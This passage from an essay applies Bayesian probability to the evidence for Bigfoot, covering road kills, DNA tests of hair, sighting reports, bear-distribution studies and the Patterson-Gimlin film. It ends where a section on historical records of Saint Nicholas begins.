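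Biologists also collect hair, often with brushes or barbed wire that snag it as an animal passes. *Grizzly Bear Noninvasive Genetic Tagging Surveys* reports that in Alberta, cameras detected grizzly bears at about 70 percent of survey sites and hair traps at 57 percent. *Protection status, human disturbance, snow cover and trapping drive density* describes a survey in the Canadian Rockies that identified 41 wolverines from 2011 to 2013, 35 of them more than once. If many more had lived there, the survey would probably have found more animals only once. Near Mount Rainier, biologists began following a female wolverine in 2016 with cameras and snagged hair, and by 2018 they could tell she was producing milk, according to the Associated Press (2018).

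Great apes also leave hair that contains usable DNA. *Mitochondrial Phylogeny Reveals Deep Intraspecific Divergence and Fine‐Scale Regional Structure in Orangutans* uses 99 hair samples that researchers collected from abandoned orangutan nests. Each yielded a complete mitochondrial genome, the small set of DNA that animals inherit from their mothers.

Droppings are easier still to find where a large animal is common. *Sex specific seasonal variation in the diet of brown bears* reports that people in Slovakia gathered 3,155 samples of brown bear droppings in two years and got usable DNA from 1,834. *Urbanization Drives Patterns of Individual Specialization but Not Dietary Diversity Among Coyotes* describes how researchers in northern Washington walked or drove set routes once a month, over several seasons between 2018 and 2021, to collect droppings. The Washington researchers were studying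 known predators and their prey, so they might have ignored a dropping that looked unfamiliar.

Animals also shed DNA into soil and streams. Testing for it is a less promising way to find Bigfoot, because a laboratory might mistake an unknown ape's DNA for contamination from the people who took the sample.

### An estimate from road kills

Bears would be the best comparison for estimating how often cars should hit Bigfoot, but the transportation department's summary has no figure for bears, so I will use cougars.

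 The estimate needs five assumptions:

- About 100 Bigfoots have lived in Washington at any one time since 1973, when the department began recording where it found carcasses.
- Each has had a tenth of a cougar's chance of becoming a recorded road kill, or 1 in 5,000 a year.
- That chance has stayed the same, and one death doesn't make another more or less likely.
- Whoever found a body would see that it was no ordinary animal, and a scientist would get to examine it.
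- Nobody would authenticate a Bigfoot body if there were no Bigfoot.

Over 50 years, these assumptions predict 100 × 50 × 1/5,000 road kills, which is one. When people expect m rare and independent accidents, the chance of none is e to the power of −m, where e is about 2.718. With m at 1, that is 37 percent, so the detection probability is 63 percent. Other assumptions give very different answers:

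| Bigfoots in Washington | Risk compared with a cougar's | Expected road kills in 50 years | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | One tenth | 0.25 | 22% |
| 100 | One tenth | 1 | 63% |
| 25 | Equal | 2.5 | 92% |
| 100 | Equal | 10 | Over 99.9% |

If someone gives Bigfoot a 10 percent chance of existing before considering road kills, and the detection probability is 63 percent, the absence of a road-killed Bigfoot multiplies the odds by 0.37 and lowers the probability to about 3.9 percent. Traffic was lighter in the 1970s, so 63 percent may be a little high. But the estimate leaves out hunters, who kill about 161 cougars a year in Washington, roughly forty times the number that crews record as road kills. Few hunters would knowingly shoot something shaped like a person, but one might mistake a Bigfoot for a bear.

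Believers also report Bigfoot far beyond Washington. If three neighbouring regions each had as many animals as Washington and equally good records, we should expect four road kills in all. The chance of none would be 1.8 percent, and the probability that Bigfoot exists would fall from 10 percent to 0.2 percent.

That is too confident, because one mistake could affect all four regions, as it could all sixty expeditions. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Bigfoot, if it exists, is so wary of roads that cars never hit it. The combined factor is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.018, or about 0.12, and the probability of Bigfoot falls only to about 1.3 percent. Most of that 1.3 percent is the probability that Bigfoot exists and avoids roads.

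Such an animal could still walk past a camera. Tribal biologists gathered data from 503 camera sites on Washington's Olympic Peninsula, according to CollisionWeek's *Mountain Lions Reduce Deer-Vehicle Collisions by Up to 76%* (2026). If each camera ran for 100 days and detected Bigfoot at the summer rate for wolverines in the North Cascades, there would be about 38 detections. If Bigfoot appeared only a hundredth as often, the chance of at least one detection would still be about 31 percent. The biologists were studying cougars and deer, but anyone who found an unknown ape in the pictures would have had strong reason to publish it.

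### Few animals, quick decay and buried dead

Believers often explain the missing bodies by saying that there are very few Bigfoots. A small population lowers the detection probability, as the table shows, but Washington also has very few wolverines, and people have found their bodies and photographed their young. People even noticed a lone wolverine that wandered along the Columbia River, which the Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife called the first confirmed report outside the Wallowa Mountains in over 30 years. However, we hear only about the strays that somebody noticed, and others may have passed through unseen.

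A population needs a minimum size to last. Wolverines disappeared from Washington in the mid-1900s and began returning in the 1990s, and those there now appear to be connected to a population in British Columbia. If a few Bigfoots in one forest also depend on others elsewhere, there must be more Bigfoots in total, and more traces of them.

Quick decay is a better explanation for the lack of bodies in the woods than for the lack of roadkill. Scavengers scatter carcasses, and damp, acidic soil can destroy bones, so hikers rarely find a dead bear either. But somebody would see a body on a highway before it rotted, and decay doesn't explain the lack of good photographs. *The truth is out there* asks where these creatures go when they die, and why the pictures are still so poor in a country with over 327 million mobile phones.

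Some believers suggest that Bigfoots bury their dead. Nobody has seen them do it or found a grave, so the main reason to believe it is the lack of bodies, which is the very thing it is meant to explain. Burial would also protect bones from scavengers, so some of them should last longer. If a Bigfoot were killed on a highway, others would have to remove the body before people found it.

Each explanation covers only some of the missing traces. To explain all of them, a believer has to suppose that the animals are few, bury their dead, and avoid cars and cameras. This combination is much less probable than any one of these suppositions alone.

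### The hairs that people sent to Oxford

Believers do have physical samples, mostly hair. In May 2012 the University of Oxford and the Museum of Zoology in Lausanne asked museums and the public for hair they thought came from Bigfoot, the Himalayan yeti or similar creatures. Sykes and his team received 57 samples. Microscopy and infrared light showed that one was plant material and another was glass fibre. The team chose 37 of the rest for genetic testing because of their origin or historic interest.

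The team cleaned a short length of each hair to remove contaminating human DNA, ground it up and copied a small piece of a mitochondrial gene called 12S. They compared each sequence with a public database of known species. Seven samples gave no result. The other 30 matched known mammals, including cows, horses, a porcupine, a Malaysian tapir and a serow, which is a goat-like animal from Asia.

Eighteen of the 30 were supposed Bigfoot hairs from the United States. Five came from black bears, four from wolves, coyotes or dogs, and three from cows. The others came from a raccoon, a sheep, a porcupine, a deer, a horse and a human.

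The piece of DNA that the team first tested is identical in modern humans and Neanderthals, so hair from a very close relative of ours would also have been identified as human. The team therefore tested a more variable piece of the human hair's DNA and found that the hair came from a modern person, probably with European ancestry on the mother's side.

Sykes and colleagues wrote that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence and that their survey could not refute the existence of unknown primates. They were right that it couldn't refute it, but the survey may still have been evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on what share of the hairs attributed to Bigfoot would really be Bigfoot's if it existed. If one in 20 were genuine, the chance of finding at least one among 18 hairs would be about 60 percent. If only one in 200 were, it would be about 9 percent.

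In The Christian Science Monitor's *How genetic sequencing is stomping on the Bigfoot myth*, Sykes recalled putting the chance that a yeti or Neanderthal hair would turn up at roughly 1 in 20. Someone who shared that estimate and thought such creatures had a 10 percent chance of existing should have lowered that chance to about 5 percent after the tests found no such hair. Someone who began at 50 percent should have lowered it only to about 47 percent, because anyone who gave the creatures even odds of existing but expected so little from the tests must have thought the tests would probably miss them.

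The tests identified the hairs that people sent in. Testing a thousand cow hairs from one farm, however carefully, would provide no evidence about Bigfoot. People searching for the animal, by contrast, choose where to look and can estimate how likely they are to find it if it is there.

### The Himalayan bears

Two of the supposed yeti hairs matched DNA from a polar bear that had died more than 40,000 years ago but, according to Sykes and his team, no modern polar bear. One hair came from an animal that a hunter had shot in Ladakh, India, about 40 years before the study. The other came from what people said was the nest of a migyhur, the local yeti, in a bamboo forest in Bhutan. The team suggested that the hairs came from an unknown kind of bear or a hybrid of polar and brown bears, but called the result preliminary.

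Edwards and Barnett corrected this in *Himalayan ‘yeti’ DNA* (2014), finding that the sequence matched a modern polar bear from Alaska, not the ancient bear. They thought that the hairs most likely came from Himalayan brown bears and that damage to the old DNA might have misled Sykes's team. Mongabay's *New study yeti hairs do not point to unknown bear species* (2015) reports that Sykes and his team admitted the mistake but still favoured a modern polar bear, and said the hairs were certainly not from an unknown primate. The journal also issued a formal correction in 2015, but this was because Sykes had listed an institution that did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *Bigfoot paper corrected because it doesn't exist* (2015).

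The underlying problem was that the piece of DNA was only 104 letters long. *No need to replace an “anomalous” primate (Primates) with an “anomalous” bear* (Gutiérrez and Pine, 2015) compared it with the same piece from 49 brown bears and 32 polar bears. The two species differed at only four positions, and at each one some brown bears had the same letter as some polar bears. The test could therefore distinguish a bear from an ape, but not a brown bear from a polar bear. Since brown bears live in the Himalayas, Gutiérrez and Pine saw no reason to suppose that the hairs came from anything else. They also found it odd that an experienced hunter who knew brown bears well could have mistaken a bear for a yeti.

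Later researchers used much more DNA. *Evolutionary history of enigmatic bears in the Tibetan Plateau–Himalaya region* (Lan, Gill and colleagues, 2017) describes a complete mitochondrial genome from a Ladakh hair that may have come from the same animal. The genome grouped with those of living Himalayan brown bears. Of the study's nine supposed yeti samples, eight came from bears and one from a dog (University at Buffalo, 2017). The dog sample was a tooth from a stuffed museum exhibit.

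### Opossum and deer

Melba Ketchum, who ran a forensic laboratory in Texas, made the boldest genetic claim. In November 2012 she announced that she had sequenced Bigfoot DNA and that the creature was part human (The Christian Science Monitor, *'Bigfoot' is part human, claims study based on purported Sasquatch DNA*). Other journals rejected her study. It appeared in February 2013 in a new journal that her team seemed to have set up itself, according to Cossins's *Bigfoot DNA is Bunk*.

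Live Science's *Bigfoot DNA Discovered?* notes that the collectors had not seen which animals left the samples. Typical descriptions were "hair found on tree" and "hair found on wire fence". Hikers or hunters could also have touched the samples, and human DNA on an animal's hair can look like a hybrid to someone who expects one.

Ketchum then agreed to let Eric Berger, a journalist at the *Houston Chronicle*, pass samples to an outside geneticist. Cossins reports in *“Bigfoot” Samples Yield Opossum DNA* that the samples contained a mixture of opossum and other species. This result is weaker evidence than a published study because the geneticist stayed anonymous and it came out on a blog. But the extraordinary claim was Ketchum's, and her own data had already failed to persuade other geneticists.

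In 1976 Peter Byrne, who ran a Bigfoot information centre, asked the FBI to examine 15 hairs attached to a tiny piece of skin. Its laboratory compared them with known hairs under a microscope and concluded that they were "of deer family origin", according to the letter in Live Science's *Bigfoot's FBI File Reveals Strange Story of a Monster Hunter*. The Hill's *FBI releases files on Bigfoot from records vault* (2019) reported the file's release on 5 June 2019, although Heinz (2025), in *Bigfoot Hunter Won't Quit After FBI Says 'Evidence' Is Just Deer Hair*, says that the FBI released it in November 2025.

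Heinz interviewed Alan Megargle, a Bigfoot hunter who doubts that DNA can settle the question because, he argues, scientists would first need several samples known to come from Bigfoot. He is right that a laboratory can't match a hair to a species missing from its database. But with enough good DNA, geneticists can work out where an unknown animal belongs on the family tree. A hair from an unknown ape would fall among the primates without matching any known one, and several such hairs from different places would be very strong evidence.

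### The silence of early travellers

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, settlers and explorers spread rapidly through the North American wilderness and wrote about the bears they met. An article from the Vatican Observatory argues that they should have written about Sasquatch too if it existed. The article reports that a Google Books search for "Sasquatch" found no solid references from before the end of the Second World War.

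But J. W. Burns popularised the name only in 1929, so a trapper who met the animal in 1820 would have called it something else. Searching for the word in records from that period would find nothing whether or not the animal existed, as with the Egyptian inscriptions and the Hittites at Hebron. A fair search would have to include hairy giants and wild men under any name, and researchers would then have to separate descriptions of an animal from tall tales.

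The lack of skins is better evidence against Bigfoot. Fur traders in the Pacific Northwest bought pelts from Indigenous hunters for decades, and naturalists were eager to obtain unfamiliar animals. Hunters' skins, skulls and horns helped zoologists recognise animals such as the okapi and the saola. If Bigfoot lived in these forests, part of one should have had a fair chance of reaching a trader or a museum, though hunters may have refused to kill something that looked so human.

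Believers reply that Indigenous peoples told stories of hairy giants long before settlers arrived. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody mentioned such a creature, and people who had lived in the forests for generations knew the animals there far better than passing travellers did. But many of these traditions describe a spirit, and treating them as inaccurate descriptions of an animal may misrepresent what the tellers meant. People also tell stories of giants in places where no giant ape has ever lived.

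The stories about Bigfoot may still be some evidence that it exists. If they were certain to arise with a real Bigfoot and had a 50 percent chance of arising without one, the likelihood ratio would be 2. That would raise the 1.3 percent probability from the road-kill estimate to about 2.5 percent. An old tooth or a piece of skin from an unknown ape would raise it far more.

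## Bigfoot sightings and the role of prior belief

Believers can object that there is evidence for Bigfoot, because thousands of people say they have seen it. One website maps about 8,000 sightings, according to Live Science's *Bigfoot?*. The Bigfoot Field Researchers Organization (BFRO), a group of enthusiasts that began collecting reports online in the 1990s, has reports from every state in the continental United States. In *The Shape of Bigfoot*, the sociologists Lewis and Bartlett (2024) list the BFRO's three highest state totals as 721 for Washington, 461 for California and 343 for Florida.

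People would sometimes mistake bears, tree stumps and other people for Bigfoot even if it didn't exist. A reported sighting is evidence for Bigfoot only to the extent that the report is more probable if the animal exists than if it doesn't.

### What one report is worth

Suppose a hiker reports seeing a seven-foot ape cross the path in daylight, and such a report is ten times as probable if Bigfoot exists as if it doesn't. Someone who began at even odds should now give Bigfoot a 91 percent chance of existing, while someone who began at one in a million should move only to about one in 100,000. The second person can believe the hiker is honest and still be almost sure the hiker made a mistake.

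Few reports are that good. Lewis and Bartlett say sightings are often brief and mostly involve one person with a partial or obscured view. Most of their interviewees who reported an encounter had not seen Bigfoot. Some had heard howls, and others said something out of sight had thrown rocks at them. The likelihood ratio for a howl at night can't be far above 1, since coyotes and other campers also howl.

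Hoaxers and cranks weaken the reports further, but they are not evidence against the animal itself. Econlib (2011) argues that the many embarrassing believers in flying saucers don't count against the existence of aliens, unless aliens would somehow suppress flying-saucer cults. One reader replied that the cultists are still a reason to distrust reports of aliens. Both points are right and apply equally to Bigfoot. Hoaxes make false reports more common, which lowers the likelihood ratio of a typical report towards 1.

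### Whether thousands of reports add up

Ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds that Bigfoot exists by 1,024. They would raise a probability of one in a million to about one in 1,000, and ten more would raise it to about a half. But if ten such reports share a cause, such as a television programme that prompted people to look for Bigfoot, together they may multiply the odds by no more than 2.

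Bigfoot reports share causes. Matt Moneymaker, who founded the BFRO, began presenting the television series *Finding Bigfoot* in 2011. He told Lewis and Bartlett that the revival of interest brought in more reports, including some of old encounters. In *A slew of new Bigfoot sightings, on-screen and off-Broadway* (Ulaby, 2026), Jessica Landau of the University of Chicago says that many sightings come from people who went looking for Bigfoot.

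Multiplying the ratios of individual reports can mislead even when the reports are independent. Suppose that mistakes and hoaxes alone would have produced 8,000 reports on average, and that real Bigfoots would have added 80. Reports would then be 1 percent more frequent if Bigfoot exists, so each seems to have a ratio of 1.01. Multiplying 1.01 by itself 8,000 times gives a number with 35 digits, which would make Bigfoot's existence practically certain.

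That calculation leaves out everyone who went into the woods and had nothing to report. If Bigfoot existed, a few of them should have seen it, so their silence counts slightly against it. For independent reports that arrive at a steady average rate, the full likelihood ratio is

1.01⁸⁰⁰⁰ × e⁻⁸⁰ ≈ 0.67

A total of 8,000 reports would lower the odds that Bigfoot exists by a third, because mistakes and hoaxes alone would have produced that many. With 8,080 reports, the odds would rise by about half. To learn anything from the total, we would have to know how many false reports to expect, to within about 1 percent, and nobody knows that. The reports of thylacines in Western Australia, long after they died out there, show only that the number of false reports can stay well above zero.

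The BFRO tries to remove bad reports. Moneymaker says that requiring a written account and a telephone number discourages some of them, and that he particularly looks for cases with several witnesses. These checks probably screen out pranksters, but they are less effective at screening out honest people who saw a bear. Several witnesses help most if they saw the creature separately, since two campers who discuss a noise in the dark can easily talk each other into the same mistake.

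### Hume and the lottery

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic argument about improbable testimony in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. In terms of probability, a report makes an event more than 50% likely only if a true report of it was more probable beforehand than a false one.

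Bigfoot would not be a miracle, because an unknown ape would break no law of nature. Reports of Bigfoot are more like the first accounts of frost heard by an Indian prince in another of Hume's examples. The prince refused to believe them, and Hume thought he reasoned correctly, since frost was unlike anything he had experienced and he needed very strong testimony to accept it. He was still wrong, because his experience was all of a warm climate and was a poor guide to cold ones. Similarly, scientists who thought the coelacanth was extinct knew little about deep water off the Comoros. People have much more experience of North American forests than the prince had of cold climates or those scientists had of that deep water.

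Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's work after his death, objected in 1767 that we believe improbable reports all the time. When a newspaper prints a winning lottery number, we believe it, although that number had almost no chance of winning. Suppose there are a million tickets and the newspaper is right 99 percent of the time. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to print any of the 999,999 other numbers, so the chance that it would print a given losing number is about one in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million. Multiplying this by the prior odds of about one in a million gives odds of about 99 to 1, so the printed number is 99 percent likely to be right.

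False reports of Bigfoot resemble one another. Lewis and Bartlett observe that even people who don't believe in Bigfoot know what it looks like and how it behaves. Someone who glimpses a dark, upright shape among trees can therefore take it for Bigfoot, and thousands of people can make the same mistake. Their agreement about its height and hair adds little evidence that Bigfoot exists. It would be much stronger evidence if people who had never heard of Bigfoot agreed on an odd detail that later turned out to be true of a captured animal.

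### Where a fair prior comes from

The estimate from road kills started with a 10 percent chance that Bigfoot exists, a figure used only for illustration. The rate at which zoologists discover comparable animals could provide a better starting point. Since 1900 they have discovered roughly one species of large land mammal every ten or twenty years. Suppose five more remain undiscovered worldwide. The United States and Canada have about 15 percent of the world's land outside Antarctica, so if location made no difference, we would expect 0.75 of these species to live there.

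Guevara (2025) suggests that new mammals are most likely to turn up in unexplored places that are hard to reach, but loggers, hunters and biologists have worked in North American forests for generations. Suppose this makes a discovery there a twentieth as likely. Suppose also that one in a hundred unknown large mammals is an ape that walks upright, which may be generous, since nobody has found fossils of any non-human ape in the Americas. The prior is then 0.75 × 1/20 × 1/100, or about one in 2,700.

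Someone else could reasonably compare Bigfoot with other famous mystery creatures, such as the Loch Ness monster, few of which have turned out to be real. Because more than one comparison is reasonable, it is more honest to give a range of priors than a single figure. Suppose there were twenty independent reports, each twice as likely if Bigfoot exists as if it doesn't. They would make Bigfoot almost certain from a prior of one in 100, but would only bring it to even odds from one in a million. A few doubtful reports that share a cause would leave Bigfoot improbable at either end of the range.

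The prior must also leave out any evidence that will be counted later. The absence of road kills multiplied the odds by about 0.12, which would lower them from one in 2,700 to about one in 22,000. But a discovery in North America already seemed unlikely because so many people had been in the forests without finding such an animal. Some of that evidence is the same as the absence of road kills, so applying both factors in full would count it twice and make Bigfoot look less probable than it should.

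### Black bears

If most Bigfoot reports are mistakes, the obvious candidate for what people are seeing is the black bear, which can stand up to seven feet tall. Jeffrey Lozier, Peter Aniello and Michael Hickerson tested this in *Predicting the distribution of Sasquatch in western North America* (2009). They took 551 reports of sightings and sounds and 95 of footprints, and used a computer model to find the climates in which people reported Bigfoot and to predict where else it should live.

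The model performed very well by the usual measure, scoring 0.983 out of a possible 1. If we picked one place with a Bigfoot report and one place at random, the model would rate the first as more suitable 98.3 percent of the time. The score measures how well the model predicts where reports come from, regardless of what the witnesses saw. The researchers also predicted how climate change would affect Bigfoot. Hickerson has called the study "tongue in cheek", but its serious purpose was to warn biologists that a model can score highly on data that may be worthless.

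The same method produced a map for black bears. The Bigfoot and bear maps scored 0.849 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). If the Bigfoot reports and bear records had come from the same distribution, chance alone would have made the maps at least this different 32 percent of the time (P = 0.32). UC Davis Fish Lab therefore describes the distributions as statistically indistinguishable. As with a small medical trial, failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, so the large overlap is better evidence that the distributions are similar.

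Floe Foxon extended the comparison to all of the United States and Canada in 2024. According to ScienceAlert, the study used the BFRO's reports and compared states and provinces, adjusting for population and forest area. Every additional 1,000 bears was associated with about 4 percent more sightings. If that increase compounds, a state with 10,000 more bears than an otherwise similar one should have about 48 percent more sightings. For 2006, the model gave an average of one sighting for every 5,000 bears. Bears could therefore account for many reports even if people rarely mistook one for Bigfoot.

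A real ape might well live where bears do, since it would need similar food and cover, so believers would also expect sightings to correlate with bear numbers. Foxon weakened this reply somewhat by controlling for forest area. If Bigfoot were simply a forest animal, forest area should predict sightings, and the number of bears should add little to the prediction. But a square mile of rich forest may suit both bears and apes better than a square mile of poor forest, and total forest area doesn't capture that difference. The correlation therefore favours mistaken identity only modestly.

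A correlation between bear populations and Bigfoot reports across states can't show what any one witness saw. States with many bears could also have more reports for another reason, such as having more campers. Researchers could test the bear explanation better by looking at changes within states over time. If people are mistaking bears for Bigfoot, reports should rise where bears return after a long absence. Where bears hibernate, reports should fall more sharply in winter than the number of people in the woods.

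Florida is hard to account for with bears, because it has many reports but few bears and relatively little forest. Hickerson, who thought Foxon's analysis "well done", asked Live Science what people there were mistaking for Bigfoot. Foxon suggested other people. ScienceAlert's *For some reason Bigfoot sightings keep showing up around bear hangouts* adds that Florida has plenty of residents who could make such a mistake. The BFRO's totals partly support this. Florida has about 15 reports per million residents, close to California's 12 and far below Washington's 90 or so. Its large total mostly reflects its population, though bears clearly can't explain every report. Florida doesn't help believers much either, since a forest ape should be rarer where there is less forest.

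Hickerson would also have preferred Foxon to use the density of bears and people instead of total numbers. Small states such as New Jersey and Connecticut have few bears in total but many per square mile, and a hiker's chance of meeting one depends on density.

When *New Scientist* covered the 2009 study, many people complained that it assumed from the start that Bigfoot doesn't exist. The maps overlap regardless of that assumption. Concluding that witnesses probably saw bears does require a low prior for Bigfoot, but this is no more biased than assuming that hoofbeats in Wyoming come from horses.

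### The Patterson-Gimlin film

The most famous evidence for Bigfoot is a film less than a minute long. In October 1967 Roger Patterson and Bob Gimlin rode into the Bluff Creek area of northern California to film footprints that other enthusiasts had reported. They said they came round a bend and met the creature. In the film, a dark, hairy figure with breasts walks along a dry creek bed, swinging its arms, and looks back over its right shoulder at the camera.

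Viewers have disagreed about the film ever since. Smith, in *‘Capturing Bigfoot’ may yet offer definitive proof*, calls it a "Rorschach test", after the inkblots in which people see different things. When one believer steadied the picture, it more clearly showed an animal to other believers and a man in a suit to sceptics. Hill (2026) doubts that anyone can get more technical detail out of old copies of grainy film, and acknowledges that nobody has found the suit or made one that looks the same.

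New evidence comes from *Capturing Bigfoot*, a documentary by Marq Evans that opened in the United States in October 2026. It shows a reel that a woman found in the safe of her father, who had worked in a film laboratory and had a family connection with Patterson. In the 40-second clip, a person in a slimmer Bigfoot suit walks into woods similar to those in the famous film. The documentary dates the clip to 1966, a year before that film, and McGill Office for Science and Society's *Bigfoot Has Always Been a Hoax* (2026) calls it a "literal dress rehearsal". Patterson's son Clint also says he learned from his mother that the 1967 film was a hoax.

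*Statement by Matt Moneymaker* replies that the date comes from marks Kodak put on the film during manufacturing, so a cameraman could have used the reel in 1968. That is a fair point, but the marks are still some evidence for 1966. Suppose a fifth of the film shot in 1968 was old enough to carry them. The marks would then be five times as probable if the clip was shot in 1966 as if it was shot in 1968.

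His other main argument comes from Bill Munns, a Hollywood effects specialist who considers the 1967 film genuine. Munns says that the clip copies the creature's walk and other details so exactly that someone must have made it afterwards, probably Patterson's brother-in-law, Al DeAtley. But the clip would also resemble the film if it were a rehearsal. The resemblance shows that the clip came second only if we already know that the film wasn't staged, which is the point in dispute. Munns also lists the creature's gait among the features that he says nobody could have faked in 1967. If a man in a cheap suit copied it exactly soon afterwards, the gait is poor evidence of an animal.

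The testimony has weaknesses too. Clint was a child in 1967 and bases his claim of a hoax only on what his mother told him, while Moneymaker says that she and Gimlin have always maintained that the film is real. Bob Heironimus, who says he wore the suit, has told inconsistent stories. He was also a central witness in Greg Long's earlier book, which accused Patterson of faking the film, so the book and the documentary aren't fully independent. Still, Clint's account is somewhat more credible because, as Smith reports, it threatened the royalties that his mother still received. Together with the clip, it makes a hoax very probable.

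Ulaby reports that some people online have avoided the problem by calling the documentary AI fiction. Evans says he used no AI-generated material. An independent laboratory could examine the reel, which would be much harder to fake than a video file. The accusation also conflicts with Moneymaker's theory, since DeAtley can't have made the clip in the 1960s if AI generated it in the 2020s. Anyone who rejects old film merely because AI could have produced something similar has even more reason to reject every new video of Bigfoot.

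Bigfoot could exist even if a film of it is fake. In Scientific American's *Bigfoot expert on the big hoax*, a Bigfoot researcher made a similar point about a supposed Bigfoot corpse in a freezer. Someone who had multiplied the odds that Bigfoot exists by five because of the Patterson-Gimlin film should now divide them by roughly five. They should also trust other films a little less, because this hoax convinced intelligent people for almost sixty years.

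### What better cameras should have changed

In 1967 few hikers carried a film camera, but now nearly all carry a phone that can take a good picture. If many Bigfoot reports were accurate, clear pictures should have started to appear. Suppose people have made 1,000 reports since such phones became common, and that one real encounter in 50 would produce a clear picture. If 300 of the reports were accurate, we should expect six clear pictures, and the chance of getting none would be about 0.25 percent. If only 20 were accurate, that chance would be 67 percent.

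So the lack of clear pictures is strong evidence that most reports are wrong, but much weaker evidence that there are no Bigfoots. Believers can answer that many encounters happen at night and that frightened people don't reach for their phones. That may be why one in 50 is a better guess than one in two, but it doesn't explain the lack of clear pictures from automatic cameras in the forest.

Blurred pictures of Bigfoot will keep appearing however good cameras become. People can recognize a hunter or a bear in a clear picture and don't count it as a picture of Bigfoot, so the pictures they do count are mostly unclear. Live Science's *New Bigfoot Image Cut Down by Occam's Razor* describes a dark, featureless figure that two brothers caught on an automatic camera in Minnesota. It looked much like a hunter with a bow, but the local hunters they asked denied being there, and two Bigfoot enthusiasts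 soon declared the picture authentic. If it had been sharp enough to show a hunter's face, nobody would have consulted the enthusiasts.

A clear picture would also be weaker evidence today than in 2010, because anyone can now make one with AI. Landau thinks a photograph or film could no longer sustain a hoax for decades. That seems right, because people now expect fakes and would want the original file, the exact location and ideally a hair sample.

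### How Bigfoot hunters weigh evidence

Lewis and Bartlett's project included 166 interviews, mostly with people who search for Bigfoot but also with anthropologists, museum curators and a few sceptics. Lewis began with well-known hunters he found on Twitter, who recommended others, so the group may not be typical of believers. The researchers wanted to understand how Bigfoot hunters reason, and Bartlett argued in Discover's *Hunting for Bigfoot Relies More on Science Than Skeptics Think* that nobody will learn much about this by dismissing them in advance.

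The dominant group of Bigfoot hunters thinks Bigfoot is an ordinary, undiscovered ape and rejects stories in which it vanishes at will. Hunters have sometimes judged evidence better than scientists. According to Sapiens' *What Bigfoot Teaches Us About Public Mistrust of Science*, the amateur hunter René Dahinden recognised a hoax at Bossburg, Washington, that the anthropologist Grover Krantz missed.

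Many of their own encounters follow a pattern that Lewis and Bartlett describe as making an absence and filling it with Bigfoot. The witness rules out one ordinary explanation after another until only Bigfoot seems to be left. Cliff Barackman, another presenter of *Finding Bigfoot*, was filming at night in North Carolina when he saw a two-legged shape through a thermal imager. He concluded it was either a human or a Sasquatch, and thought it didn't walk like a human. He admitted it "wasn't a good sighting".

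Identifying something by elimination is sound if the list of possibilities is complete and all the others have definitely been ruled out. Barackman couldn't be that sure he had ruled out a human. Suppose a person was 1,000 times as likely as a Bigfoot to be on that hill, and a Bigfoot was 20 times as likely as a person to walk in the strange way he saw. The odds would still be 50 to 1 that he saw a person.

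Some encounters are harder to explain. Shane Corson was camping near Mount Hood, in Oregon, when he heard knocking and stamping around the tents two nights in a row. On the second night a rock landed in the camp, and he saw a huge arm, shoulder and head swing out from behind a tree. He had considered elk, raccoons and bears. A month later he went back and measured a branch that had been above the creature's head, and estimated its height at seven feet or slightly more. If he remembered the right branch and judged the scene correctly, he didn't see a bear walking past. But he saw the creature for seconds, at night, after being badly frightened, and he had been a Bigfoot researcher for years when he told Lewis the story.

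Later knowledge can change how a person interprets an encounter. In 1999, as a teenager, Matt Pruitt went with friends to a cabin that local people said was haunted. They heard branches breaking, wood striking wood and some kind of voices, and ran. Nobody thought of Bigfoot at the time. Pruitt later learned that Bigfoot hunters believe the animals communicate by knocking on wood, and he reinterpreted the night as a Bigfoot encounter. The sounds had fitted a ghost just as well, so they can't be good evidence for Bigfoot over a ghost, or for either over ordinary causes such as falling branches and other teenagers.

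The hunters' knowledge of Bigfoot's habits is doubtful. Barackman said that the figure on the hill froze in mid-step, which he called "known Sasquatch behaviour". Hunters know of this behaviour only from earlier reports, and nobody has confirmed that any of those reports described a real Bigfoot. People may accept a report because they believe in Bigfoot, then use it to describe how Bigfoot behaves. If they then accept a new report because it fits that description, much of its apparent strength comes from the original belief.

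### Counting the prior twice

Using a prior to interpret unclear evidence is reasonable. Blurred prints in the snow rightly suggest a bear in bear country and a dog on an island without bears. Likewise, a Bigfoot hunter and a sceptic who hear the same knock in the forest may disagree about what probably made it without either reasoning badly.

The mistake comes when they use those conclusions as new evidence, which can move their estimates further apart even if the knock favoured neither side. Suppose the hunter gives Bigfoot an 80 percent chance of existing, the sceptic gives it 20 percent, and the knock was equally probable whether or not Bigfoot exists. Neither should change their estimate. But the hunter decides the knock was probably Bigfoot and counts it as a fresh sign with a ratio of 4, the same odds the hunter already gave Bigfoot. That raises the hunter's estimate from 80 percent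 to 94 percent. The sceptic decides it was probably a branch, counts it as another false alarm with a ratio of one quarter, and drops from 20 percent to 6 percent.

Sceptics can also count a prior twice by using it to discount the evidence. Suppose the hiker's report is ten times as probable if Bigfoot exists as if it doesn't, but a sceptic treats the ratio as 2 because Bigfoot is so unlikely. The sceptic then multiplies that ratio by a low prior, so Bigfoot's improbability lowers the result twice. A person can estimate the ratio without deciding whether Bigfoot exists.

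A sceptic can reasonably trust a witness less after hearing an incredible story, just as people doubt a thermometer that reads 200 degrees in a living room. If a hiker who reported seeing Bigfoot reports another sighting a week later, the sceptic has good reason to give the second report a lower likelihood ratio, because the first made it more likely that the hiker is careless.

The hunter and the sceptic could measure the ratio for knocks. They could leave recorders for the same number of nights in a forest where people report Bigfoot and in a similar forest on an island where nobody thinks it lives. Someone who doesn't know which forest each recording came from could then count the knocks. If the counts are about the same, the hunter should stop treating knocks as signs of Bigfoot. If the forest with Bigfoot reports has many more, the sceptic should want to know what is making them.

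## Historical records of Saint Nicholas the bishop

No surviving text from the lifetime of Nicholas, bishop of Myra, certainly mentions him. The traditional date of his death is 6 December 343, although other accounts give years from 335 to 352.

### The sources in order of date

Roger Pearse, who commissions translations of early Christian texts, reproduces a useful list of sources in *Negotiating the use of another translation*. The list compares the dates given by two specialists, Gustav Anrich, who edited the Greek texts in 1913 and 1917, and Gerardo Cioffari, who ran a research centre on Nicholas in Bari, Italy. Cioffari usually prefers earlier dates. Many of the texts are Lives, which are admiring biographies of saints.

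| Source | Date | Years after 343 |
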